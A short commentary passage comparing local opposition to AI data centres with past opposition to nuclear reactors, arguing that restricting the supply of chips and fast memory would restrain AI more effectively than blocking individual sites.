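Data centres are the part of AI that most resembles nuclear power. They are large, expensive and slow to build, and they need consent from neighbours who bear many of the burdens. Opposition to them could therefore last for decades, as opposition to reactors did. But refusing a data centre, unlike refusing a reactor, doesn't keep the technology out of a town, because its offices, schools and police can still use AI.

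If governments wanted to restrain AI itself, they would do better to restrict the supply of chips. The countries where the three main makers of fast memory have their factories could do this without inspecting every AI laboratory. The restriction would also affect projects in deserts and on federal land, where there are few neighbours to object. It would not affect chips already installed, which would become more valuable to their owners.
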